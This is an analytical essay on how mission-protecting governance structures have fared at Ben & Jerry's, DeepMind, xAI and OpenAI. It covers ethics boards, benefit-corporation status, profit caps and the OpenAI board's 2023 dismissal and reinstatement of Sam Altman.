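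Critics usually conclude that guardians will do too little, because investors, founders and employees with stock will wear them down. Fried and Reiter accept that danger but add that guardians who answer to nobody may also do too much, and may choose actions that backfire because they don't bear the consequences of their mistakes. Fried and Reiter call it "double trouble" when guardians harm investors and also set back the mission as the guardians themselves understand it. On their account, Ben & Jerry's directors cost Unilever's shareholders billions of dollars, and Zinger ended up with a permanent right to make the sales the directors wanted to stop.

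Fried and Reiter find only three companies with such guardians: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They count only companies with outside investors and a mission that conflicts sharply with those investors' interests from the beginning. This excludes Patagonia and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, because neither has outside investors. Fried and Reiter count the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss its chief executive in 2023 as a second case of double trouble. They consider Anthropic safer for investors because a large enough majority of its stockholders can end the trust that appoints most of its board.

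Hershey and Novo Nordisk have outside investors but fail the second requirement. Hershey's school and the Novo Nordisk Foundation's grants both depend on the companies' profits, so a guardian that sacrificed either company's profit would hurt its own cause. The foundation's other aim, a stable basis for its companies, requires little more than keeping control.

This explains why neither body is likely to start a boycott. But an aligned guardian doesn't guarantee that investors are safe, as Hershey's shareholders learned when the sale was blocked.

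Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will freely choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. They also doubt that guardians at one or two AI developers would do society much good, because rivals would take up any profitable projects the guardians turned down.

### How much the precedent proves

Two breakdowns in two fully insulated companies are limited evidence, because two out of two would happen a quarter of the time even if such a structure had only an even chance of breaking down. Ben & Jerry's board also worked for about 20 years without a public fight, longer than any AI developer's arrangement has existed. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they have only two such cases and do not claim that guardians always fail. Their more modest point, that a structure has to survive successors its designers never met, seems to me the stronger one.

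The harm to investors is harder to measure than the paper suggests. Unilever's shares fell by about 6% in July 2021, a loss of almost $10 billion in market value, but the company published disappointing results at the same time, and the news report that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. They did not separate the two causes with an event study, as Sitkoff and Klick did for Hershey. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but a longer period includes more unrelated news. New York's $111 million of stock was less than 0.1% of Unilever's value, and selling it took no cash from the company. The lawsuits and bad publicity harmed Unilever, but it is unproven that the boycott caused a loss of billions.

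Whether the directors defeated their own mission depends on what they wanted. They failed completely if they wanted to stop the ice cream from being sold in the settlements, but partly succeeded if they wanted Ben & Jerry's to stop taking part in those sales, since Zinger now runs a separate business. They also won money for Palestinian farmers. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding.

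The two sides also disagree about whether the boycott was part of the mission. Fried and Reiter point out that the founding documents list 11 priorities, mostly about sustainability, ingredients and charity, and describe the mission as "nonpartisan". Ben & Jerry's had also agreed in 2000 to help Unilever obtain the right to sell in Israel. The directors answer that the company launched a "Peace Pop" against Cold War military spending in 1988, long before the sale. They add that a license agreement required the board's consent before Unilever launched products in countries with significant human rights abuses. This evidence makes it hard to accept that the historical mission excluded foreign policy, but it does not show that the boycott was wise.

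An AI developer's trustees would mostly decide questions about harm that the product itself might do, such as whether to delay a model for safety testing, whereas Ben & Jerry's boycott concerned a conflict that its products did not cause. Ben & Jerry's board had its quietest years when it dealt with factories and ingredients, which suggests that such boards may do better when they focus on the product. But "benefit humanity" is a much vaguer instruction than a list of 11 priorities, and experts disagree about which models are dangerous. Blocking an important model could also cost investors far more than losing the Israeli ice-cream business.

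Unilever's conduct explains part of the outcome. Its chief executive at Ben & Jerry's added the promise to stay in Israel, so the company and its board publicly contradicted each other on the first day. The directors say Unilever initially supported their decision, while Fried and Reiter say it objected. Unilever then made the sale that turned the boycott into a permanent right for Zinger. Unilever chose that result, so the guardians are not solely to blame, although they could have foreseen that an owner facing lawsuits and divestment would look for a way out.

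The sale, the blocked statements and the emptied board also cast doubt on whether these guardians were ever "fully insulated". Fried and Reiter reply that everyone, including Unilever, treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years. But they published their paper in May 2026, three months before Castel ruled that the directors could not sue for the company. If that ruling stands, Ben & Jerry's is at least as good an example of guardians with too little power. The directors could start a costly public fight, but they could not keep a sympathetic chief executive, publish a statement or get most of their claims before a jury.

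## DeepMind and xAI: public-benefit aims under a commercial parent

DeepMind and xAI now belong to large commercial groups, and neither has a foundation or trust above it to protect its mission. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had an ethics board whose members Google never named. xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, removed the public-benefit clause from its charter after about 14 months. Ben & Jerry's directors, by contrast, could cite a published agreement when they fought Unilever.

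### DeepMind's sale and the ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Its mission was to "solve intelligence" and use the result to solve everything else. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do intellectual work as well as people can. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 investigation based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, reports that Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million. Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating for DeepMind to remain a separate entity that could use Google's money and computers. He did not need to sell, because DeepMind had cash and a plan to fund its research by designing games.

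The ethics board became public when *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported a leak about it as news of the sale broke. Three years later, The Guardian found that senior DeepMind staff would confirm that the board existed but would not say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever met.

The Ethics Board may have had considerable formal power. A person familiar with the sale told Hodson that Google and DeepMind had signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract drafted by senior London barristers. It reportedly gave the board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind created, so that Google could not take it over unilaterally. Another source said that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

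If that account is right, Google accepted a real but narrow limit on its ownership. The limit applied only to AGI, and experts disagree about what would count as AGI. It would not have covered a decision to release an ordinary product a few months early. The founders were also poorly placed to supervise the company independently, because they ran it and had money at stake in the sale. Hodson put Hassabis's stock at around £100 million and reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had delayed the founders' payouts by two years.

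The agreement may also have been hard to enforce, because DeepMind was the obvious party to sue if Google broke it, and Google owned DeepMind. Ben & Jerry's directors had the same difficulty with Unilever. The barristers may have found a way around this, but outsiders cannot check without seeing the agreement.

The founders probably had more power through their staff than through the contract. Many researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and rivals would have hired them at once. DeepMind's scientific successes also brought Google good publicity when it badly needed some. Such leverage can be effective, but only while the people who hold it stay and want to use it.

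### What happened to DeepMind Health

In 2016 Suleyman set up a health division, whose main product, Streams, would warn doctors when a patient was deteriorating. Because the work required patient records, he also created an Independent Review Panel. He promised that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services".

Google announced its own health division in November 2018, and five days later news broke that it would absorb DeepMind Health. Hodson reported that the partner hospitals had three days' notice. DeepMind answered that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent, and that the change did not allow Google to use the data for other products. No misuse of patient data has been proven, but DeepMind Health, which had made the promise, no longer controlled its own future.

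One panel member, Mike Bracken, had already resigned in December 2017. According to several people familiar with the matter, he thought the panel was largely window-dressing, and Suleyman scoffed when he asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, said it was more radical than Bracken had expected, because its members owed no duty of confidentiality and could criticize the company openly. Both men may have been right, since the panel could embarrass DeepMind but had no vote on whether Google took over the division.

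### Alphabet and the talks that ended in 2021

In October 2015, between the sale and the health dispute, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, put the company under a new holding company, Alphabet. Search and advertising stayed in Google, while several ventures that were more speculative became separate subsidiaries. Alphabet began reporting Google's results separately from those of the other ventures, and it kept the ten-vote shares that gave Page and Brin a majority of the votes.

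This holding layer could reduce the agency costs that investors bear when executives hide a favorite project's losses inside a very profitable business. It gave a mission no comparable protection, and closer attention to losses may have made DeepMind's position harder. The laboratory lost £282 million in 2017, when it spent £200 million on staff and billed other Alphabet companies £54 million. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, was known for her interest in unprofitable subsidiaries, and AI researchers wondered privately whether DeepMind would draw her attention next. Hodson considered the laboratory lucky to have a sympathizer in Page, then Alphabet's chief executive. Page handed the job to Sundar Pichai in December 2019.

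DeepMind negotiated for more independence from Google but told its staff in late April 2021 that the talks had failed, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a Verge article about Parmy Olson's reporting for the Wall Street Journal. The founders had proposed, among other things, giving DeepMind the same legal structure as a nonprofit, because they believed no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google replied that this made no sense given how much money it had invested. DeepMind's annual loss had by then reached £477 million.

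Google had reason to object to a nonprofit DeepMind, which could have sold it services but, under the nondistribution constraint, could not have paid it profits. Alphabet would have kept covering the losses without a claim on any later surplus. Its directors could perhaps have justified that to shareholders as necessary to keep the researchers, but this would have been difficult to argue every year. A golden share like the one at Cafédirect would have cost Alphabet less, because Alphabet would have kept the profits while a separate body held a veto over certain uses of the technology.

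DeepMind described the talks more mildly, telling The Verge that it had explored "different structures within the Alphabet group" and still had operational autonomy. But according to the reporting, the Advanced Technology Review Council, staffed mostly by senior Google executives, would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's future work. Even if these executives were well informed and conscientious, they worked for the company that wanted to sell the products, so the arrangement lacked the separation between managing and approving a decision that Fama and Jensen considered essential. The Journal's report did not mention the earlier Ethics Board.

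### DeepMind's position in 2026

Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, in April 2023, according to *Google's big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*. The combined unit, Google DeepMind, develops Google's Gemini models.

In August 2026, Hassabis stopped running DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai. His responsibilities include frontier research, the Gemini models and the Gemini app, according to The Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*. He is therefore responsible for both the research and a consumer product built on it.

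*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that engineers feared the old firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind kept its research autonomy. The change may also be smaller than it looks, since Peers argues in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu already ran the laboratory day to day.

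Unlike Novo Nordisk's foundation, the new chair does not add a layer of control. A company's chair leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive, whereas Pichai described Hassabis's role as advising Kavukcuoglu and his teams. The founders' informal leverage has probably weakened too. Nolan reported that in one week in June, Google lost a co-lead of Gemini to OpenAI and the co-inventor of AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, to Anthropic.

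Google accepts some public-benefit forms. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August to start Discovery Loop, an independent public benefit corporation in which Google will invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Investors can share in the profits of a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit structure that DeepMind's founders wanted would not have allowed.

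### How xAI gained and dropped its benefit status

xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation in March 2023, according to the investment research company Sacra, in Sacra's *xAI Ends Public Benefit Status*. Nevada's form resembles the Delaware public benefit corporation. The Decoder quoted xAI's stated purpose, to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". That wording would suit a bakery as well as an AI developer, and it gave directors no guidance on when a model was safe enough to release. The reporting duty was stricter than Delaware's, at least in principle, because Nevada expected a yearly assessment and a public report.

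xAI had removed the benefit language from its charter by 9 May 2024, according to Nevada's records, but did not announce the change. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had become public benefit corporations. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, made the same mistake that month in a filing in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

CNBC reported the change in August 2025, more than 15 months after it took effect. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had found the filings. It accused xAI of using the status for publicity before abandoning it, according to a summary of CNBC's report posted on Dailymotion. xAI did not answer questions about the change and has given no public reason for it.

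xAI may have had innocent reasons for ending its directors' legal duty to consider the public, such as saving the cost of yearly reports or making the company simpler for investors. Its long silence about the change is harder to excuse, because customers, journalists and prospective employees went on believing that the duty still applied.

### Whether dropping the status changed xAI's conduct

The most direct evidence is that xAI never published a benefit report, according to a summary of CNBC's findings on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. xAI was a benefit corporation for only about 14 months, so it probably missed just one yearly report. Still, it neglected a benefit corporation's most visible duty, so this part of its conduct didn't change when it gave up the status.

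Critics point to Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI ran natural gas turbines at a new data center after giving up its benefit corporation status and, by MEXC's account, ignored pollution rules. This sequence does not prove that giving up the status caused xAI's conduct. xAI was building extremely fast and needed electricity. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first group of computers there came online in 122 days. Pollution rules apply to every company, whatever its charter. Directors of a benefit corporation would also have had to weigh the neighbors' air against that speed, but they could still have chosen speed.

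Sacra argues that xAI removed one of the few formal legal checks on a company that put speed first. Shareholders did lose the ability to complain that the directors had failed to balance profit against the public benefit, but this check was probably very weak in practice. Musk controlled the company, outsiders had no claim, and critics say Nevada law shields companies even from their own shareholders. We cannot tell whether the directors ever weighed profit against the public benefit, because no minutes of a decision in which the public benefit came up have been made public.

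### The mergers with X and SpaceX

On 28 March 2025, xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also controlled. A holding company, X.AI Holdings Corp., became the parent of both businesses. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired X.AI Holdings on 2 February 2026. SpaceX recast its past accounts to include all three businesses because they had been "under common control".

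The official reason for the second merger was to put data centers in orbit. SpaceX's *S-1* (2026) argues that its reusable rockets and satellite factories can deploy large amounts of computing power there quickly and cheaply. The accounts suggest that the AI segment's need for money was a more immediate reason. In 2025 the segment, which includes X, had revenue of $3.2 billion, an operating loss of $6.4 billion and capital spending of $12.7 billion. SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses together made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion, so adding the AI segment resulted in a combined operating loss of $2.6 billion.

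These mergers could reduce an agency cost. When one person runs several companies with different investors, he can move staff, data, chips and business opportunities to whichever company suits him. If the companies merge, their investors own shares in the same company, and he has less to gain from favoring one business over another. The benefit is incomplete because Musk still runs the carmaker Tesla, and SpaceX's charter lets him engage in businesses that compete directly with SpaceX, as Fortune (2026) reported.

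The mergers themselves also create a conflict of interest, as any merger does when one person controls both sides. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that he owns 40% of the buyer and 70% of the company being sold, and the buyer pays $1 billion too much in cash. He loses $400 million as an owner of the buyer but gains $700 million as a seller, a net gain of $300 million at the expense of the buyer's other shareholders. If he owned more of the buyer than of the company being sold, he would gain from a price that was too low.

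| Holding company | Main use | Agency cost it could reduce | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, from 2015 | Separate reporting; founders keep control | Executives hiding losses in side ventures | DeepMind's dependence on Alphabet for money |
| X.AI Holdings, from 2025 | Putting an AI developer and a social network under one owner | Musk favoring one of the two over the other | Public benefit, which xAI had already dropped from its charter |
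| SpaceX, from 2026 | Capital for data centers; founder keeps control | The same conflict between rockets and AI | Musk's power over every major decision |

All the costs in the third column fall on investors. The reduce-or-relocate test counts losses to the mission's beneficiaries. These layers could do little to reduce those losses because they were not designed to supervise decisions about safety.

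### Control of SpaceX after its listing

SpaceX priced its initial public offering at $135 a share, with trading due to start on 12 June 2026 (SpaceX, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). The company offered about 556 million Class A shares for $75 billion and gave the underwriters a 30-day option to buy up to 83 million more. Each Class A share carries one vote, and each Class B share carries ten. Before the listing, Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of the votes (investingLive, 2026). SpaceX projected that he would have about 82.4% afterwards, or 82.3% if the underwriters used their whole option. The offering would therefore raise $75 billion for the company while reducing his share of the votes by less than three percentage points.

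Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the board. Unlike Cloudflare's founders, Musk could fall below half of all votes and still choose most of the directors, as long as he kept a majority of the Class B votes. SpaceX also qualifies as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it can skip some of the exchange's governance requirements.

CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, and two New York officials objected to these rules in a letter before the filing became public. According to Fortune (2026), they expected Musk to have 79% of the control with 42% of the equity. On those figures, a decision that destroyed $1 billion of value would cost him $420 million and the other shareholders $580 million.

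That gap is smaller than the one at Novo Nordisk, where the foundation's holding company has 77% of the votes and 28% of the capital. By this measure, Musk has more reason than the foundation to care about his company's value. More importantly, the foundation is bound by a charter, has its own board and is overseen by a public authority, while Musk holds his votes personally and may use them for any lawful purpose. He could delay a model for three months of safety tests even if every other shareholder objected, or refuse a delay that his whole safety staff recommended.

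### Whether the parents owed the mission anything

Alphabet is an ordinary Delaware corporation, so its directors may protect DeepMind's mission only as a way to serve shareholders. Nobody outside the company has a right to demand that they protect it.

SpaceX says in its prospectus that it looks for markets that are "useful for humanity" and also offer trillion-dollar opportunities. This business strategy does not specify what directors should do when a useful precaution would reduce profits, and stating it in a prospectus does not create the balancing duty that xAI once had.

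Google's reported agreement with DeepMind is the only known promise that might still bind either parent. No public account shows whether it remains in force or who would sit on the Ethics Board today. This could soon matter, because the agreement was to take effect once DeepMind created AGI, and Hassabis wrote in his August 2026 message to staff, quoted by Axios, that he felt AGI was "close at hand".

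## OpenAI from 2015 to 2024: a nonprofit above a capped-profit company

DeepMind's founders wanted a nonprofit structure, but Google refused. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and its directors kept formal control of the business after it took money from investors. In November 2023 they used that control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but agreed within five days to reinstate him. Much of the evidence from inside OpenAI comes from Musk's lawsuit accusing its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission, which went to trial in 2026. The witnesses testified under oath, but lawyers trying to win the case chose the questions and many of the documents.

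### Why the nonprofit added a for-profit arm

Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015, and at first it ran on donations and cheap computing. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, found that Amazon supplied $50 million of computing for $10 million. Microsoft then offered $50 million of computing over three years. In 2017, Musk and Altman asked Microsoft for far more, including 10,000 servers to train a system that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives decided this would cost too much.

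Many rival laboratories had an advantage over OpenAI because they belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and did not pay market rates for computing (Fortune, 2019). Musk, OpenAI's biggest early donor, left its board in February 2018 and reduced his support.

As a nonprofit, OpenAI could not sell shares or promise its surplus to backers, and its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. In March 2019 they announced a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, which could offer investors and employees a limited share of future profits. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company and said that no existing legal structure struck the right balance. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion that July.

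Donors to OpenAI had no vote on the creation of its commercial arm. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, heard about the plan in March 2018 and wondered in an email whether the big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had paid to gather researchers for an open project so that it could become a closed, profit-making one.

### The chain from the nonprofit to the operating company

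By 2023, OpenAI had four main entities. The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., owned all of OpenAI GP LLC. "GP" stands for general partner, the partner that runs a partnership while limited partners put in money. OpenAI GP controlled the for-profit side. There, a holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and most investors, and owned most of the operating company, OpenAI Global, LLC. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes Microsoft as having a minority economic interest in OpenAI Global, which Fried and Reiter put at 49%.

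| Entity | What it owned | What it decided | What it shielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. (nonprofit) | All of OpenAI GP, an interest in the holding company, and profits above the caps | Who ran the business, and when it had achieved AGI | The mission, from investors' votes |
| OpenAI GP LLC | The general partner's powers | Matters for the for-profit side, under the nonprofit's directors | The nonprofit's other assets, from business debts |
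| Holding company | Most of OpenAI Global | Little of its own | The nonprofit's control, from dilution as more people received interests |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | The business | Research, products and contracts, through its executives | Its owners, from its debts |

Ordinary business law protected the nonprofit from the partnership's debts. A general partner is normally liable for everything the partnership owes, so founders often give that role to a limited liability company with few assets of its own. The structure also protected the nonprofit from investors' votes, which was more unusual. Investors bought a claim on profits but got no say over the nonprofit's directors, who elected one another.

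The operating company's contract with its investors also put the company's duty to the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit" (quoted in Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*). Fried and Reiter add that the paperwork advised investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of the directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

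On paper, this duty was stronger than the balancing duty in a public benefit corporation (PBC). OpenAI's directors could have delayed a model for three months of safety tests without weighing the cost to investors. But OpenAI had created the duty by contract, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain points out. The parties to a contract can replace it, and OpenAI did so in October 2025, when the for-profit became a PBC, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

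### How the profit cap worked

The cap limited each investor's total return to a multiple of the original investment:

investor's payout = the smaller of (profits due on the investment) and (multiple × investment)

Any profits above the cap went to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times their investment. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach its cap at $1 billion. The nonprofit would receive nothing from the profits due on that investment until they exceeded $1 billion. If they came to $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the other $500 million would go to the nonprofit. Ground News' *Michigan's $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot* reports that the University of Michigan invested $20 million and has a target payout of $2 billion, which is also 100 times the investment.

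In July 2019, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the profit cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and she doubted that it was "terribly constraining". She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from selling computing to OpenAI.

OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected to cap investors' returns at lower multiples in later rounds. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated the caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were in "single digits". The post also cited press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged.

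Evidence from the trial supports both points, at least for Microsoft. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by then, so the $92 billion target was about seven times its investment. GeekWire reported that a footnote in the memo to Microsoft's board gave a 20% annual increase from 2025, which could roughly double the return in four years.

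Raising a cap by 20% a year weakens it considerably. A $10 million investment with a multiple of ten starts with a cap of $100 million. After ten yearly increases, the cap would be about $619 million. The nonprofit would receive an excess only if the investor's profits exceeded a limit that was growing faster than most companies do.

Even a fixed cap would have had little effect on how carefully OpenAI behaved before it became enormously profitable, because the cap only determined who would get the money after that. An investor with a $1 billion cap who had received only $50 million had as much reason to want an early release as any ordinary shareholder.

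### Microsoft's rights before 2025

Fortune (2025) reported that investors had no votes on OpenAI's management decisions. Microsoft could, however, veto some larger ones. An OpenAI memo from June 2019 listed "Major Decisions" that needed approval from limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed $1 billion, 85% of the total, so none of them could pass without its approval.

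Under the terms in the memo, Microsoft could have used that veto to stop OpenAI from keeping a promise it had made three months earlier. OpenAI had said that, to avoid a dangerous race, it was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values, even if investors received nothing.

Microsoft also received the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, along with a commercial license to its technology. The license excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's directors decided when OpenAI had built it. If they had declared that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft would have lost access to the most valuable technology. The directors never used this power before 2025, and doing so would have antagonized the company that supplied OpenAI's computers.

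Microsoft invested in stages, so it could influence OpenAI's priorities between rounds without a seat on the board. In February 2021, while negotiating for more investment, Altman told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Mira Murati, later OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her in 2022 that a $100 million revenue target was important for keeping Microsoft's investments coming.

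### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, the nonprofit's board had six members. Three were OpenAI executives: Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive.

Sutskever told the court that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", RTÉ reported. In an earlier deposition, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he described a 52-page memo he wrote at the outside directors' request. He sent it by disappearing email and kept it from Altman, fearing that Altman would find a way to make the discussions about him "disappear".

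On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had hindered its ability to do its job. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit hours later. According to Lopatto (2026), Altman testified that he told the directors a blog post was a terrible way to break the news, and that they said it was too late to stop it.

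The directors had chosen Murati as interim chief executive and told her the night before. She warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. Over the weekend, Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary to employ Altman, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly on Sunday night that Microsoft would hire him and key members of his team. The directors meanwhile replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch.

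On Monday, most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Fried and Reiter report that 700 out of 770 signed, while Field (2026) reports more than 750 in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed.

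Employees had a lot of money at stake because investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy shares from them, and OpenAI's collapse would have ended the sale. The sale closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion or more, nearly three times its value less than ten months earlier.

Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave much more credible. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that hiring the team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. That is about $32 million for each of 770 people. Nobody can say how many signed for the money, out of loyalty to Altman, or because the directors had explained so little. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own equity.

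By the following Wednesday, Altman was chief executive again, but he did not rejoin the board until March 2024. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send a nonvoting observer.

Altman had discussed possible directors with Microsoft by text message before the deal was final. Nadella answered "No" to one name, and Scott gave another a "Strong strong no". Nadella testified that he objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also said that people at OpenAI had asked for his views and that its board was free to ignore them. Even so, Altman, the dismissed chief executive, and Microsoft, a major investor, were helping to choose the directors who would supervise him.

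### Formal control and practical control

The directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman without asking a shareholder, and nobody could vote them out. But OpenAI's value lay largely in its researchers and its access to computing. The nonprofit owned neither, and the researchers could resign in protest. Novo Nordisk's foundation could replace most of a board so quickly because the company would keep its factories and patents even if employees resigned.

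During the crisis, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that she was "definitely" wrong in November 2023.

Toner's view makes sense in principle, because a nonprofit that exists to make AI safe should be willing to close a dangerous company. But closing OpenAI would probably not have stopped the work. Most of the researchers would have continued it under Altman at Microsoft, an ordinary company whose directors answer to shareholders, with no nonprofit above it. The directors of OpenAI therefore could not protect the public by destroying the company, and the staff could see that.

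Microsoft was the only company with both a license to the technology and enough computers ready for the team. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, recalled Nadella describing Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). She took this to mean complete control. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she has children with Musk.

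Nadella denied demanding Altman's return and said Microsoft was trying to stabilize OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Courthouse News reports that he also told the court he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk. He may well be right about his intentions, but an offer made for that reason would undermine the board as much as a demand would.

### Whether the directors had too much power or too little

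Fried and Reiter count the episode as "double trouble". They argue that the directors nearly wiped out the company because they answered to nobody, and that they also failed by their own standards. Altman stayed, most of the guardians left, and Murati and Sutskever later started competing companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors appointed by people with money at risk would have caused such a crisis.

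The danger to investors was real but passed quickly, and the share sale went ahead within three months at a far higher valuation. The damage to safety is harder to judge. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported testimony from Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, who worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had closed two teams that worked on the risks of advanced AI, including hers, though it might have done so anyway as it turned toward products. Although Fried and Reiter count Murati among the more safety-minded staff, she testified that her complaints about Altman were "completely management related".

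It is also unclear how much safety concerns contributed to the dismissal. In March 2024, the new board published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not release the full report, and Zilis complained that the public never learned what had happened.

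Trust and safety are less separate than the summary suggests, because directors can't supervise safety if they don't believe what managers tell them. McCauley testified that directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust Altman. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT a year earlier without telling the board in advance, and she and Toner learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. Altman described the launch as a research preview of existing technology and said the board had discussed a chat product for months. He also told the court that he "was not trying to deceive the board", ABC7 News reported.

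By their own account, the former directors did what a nonprofit board is meant to do. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board should not accept unreliable information from a chief executive and may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour, and he assumed their version of the facts was true, so his testimony supports the principle more than the directors' decision. Toner and McCauley concluded from their defeat that AI companies must not be left to govern themselves, as they argued in The Economist in May 2024.

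The directors had little leverage, and they used it poorly. Murati had supplied most of the evidence in Sutskever's memo, so her public support might have persuaded other employees that the dismissal was justified. Toner complained that Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow without realizing that "she was the wind". But the directors gave Murati less than a day to prepare and apparently did not secure her support before the dismissal.

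Sutskever's deposition most weakens the directors' case. He called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". In his memo, he had accused Altman of, among other things, misleading Murati about whether the model GPT-4 Turbo needed a review by OpenAI's internal safety board. Sutskever heard this from Murati and never checked it with Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misrepresented. When asked at the deposition, he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned the "critical importance" of firsthand knowledge.

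The accusations may still have been true. In recorded testimony in 2026, Murati again described Altman as telling different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But the directors had no properly investigated finding to show their staff. WilmerHale also noted that they had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

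The directors had a reason for secrecy, since an open inquiry might have failed before it started if Sutskever was right that Altman would have shut down the discussions. But acting in secret meant they could not test their evidence or win over the people they would need. A board with its own investigators or a standing right to question employees would have had a better option. Poor information therefore seems the most convincing explanation for how the directors handled the dismissal, while the staff's ability to leave explains why they could not recover from their mistakes.

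This is a serious problem for Fried and Reiter's view that such guardians have too much power. Directors accountable to investors might have been less willing to risk the company, but they would have had the same trouble finding out what the chief executive was doing, and less reason to care about a safety review he skipped.

### Which agency costs the intermediate entities reduced

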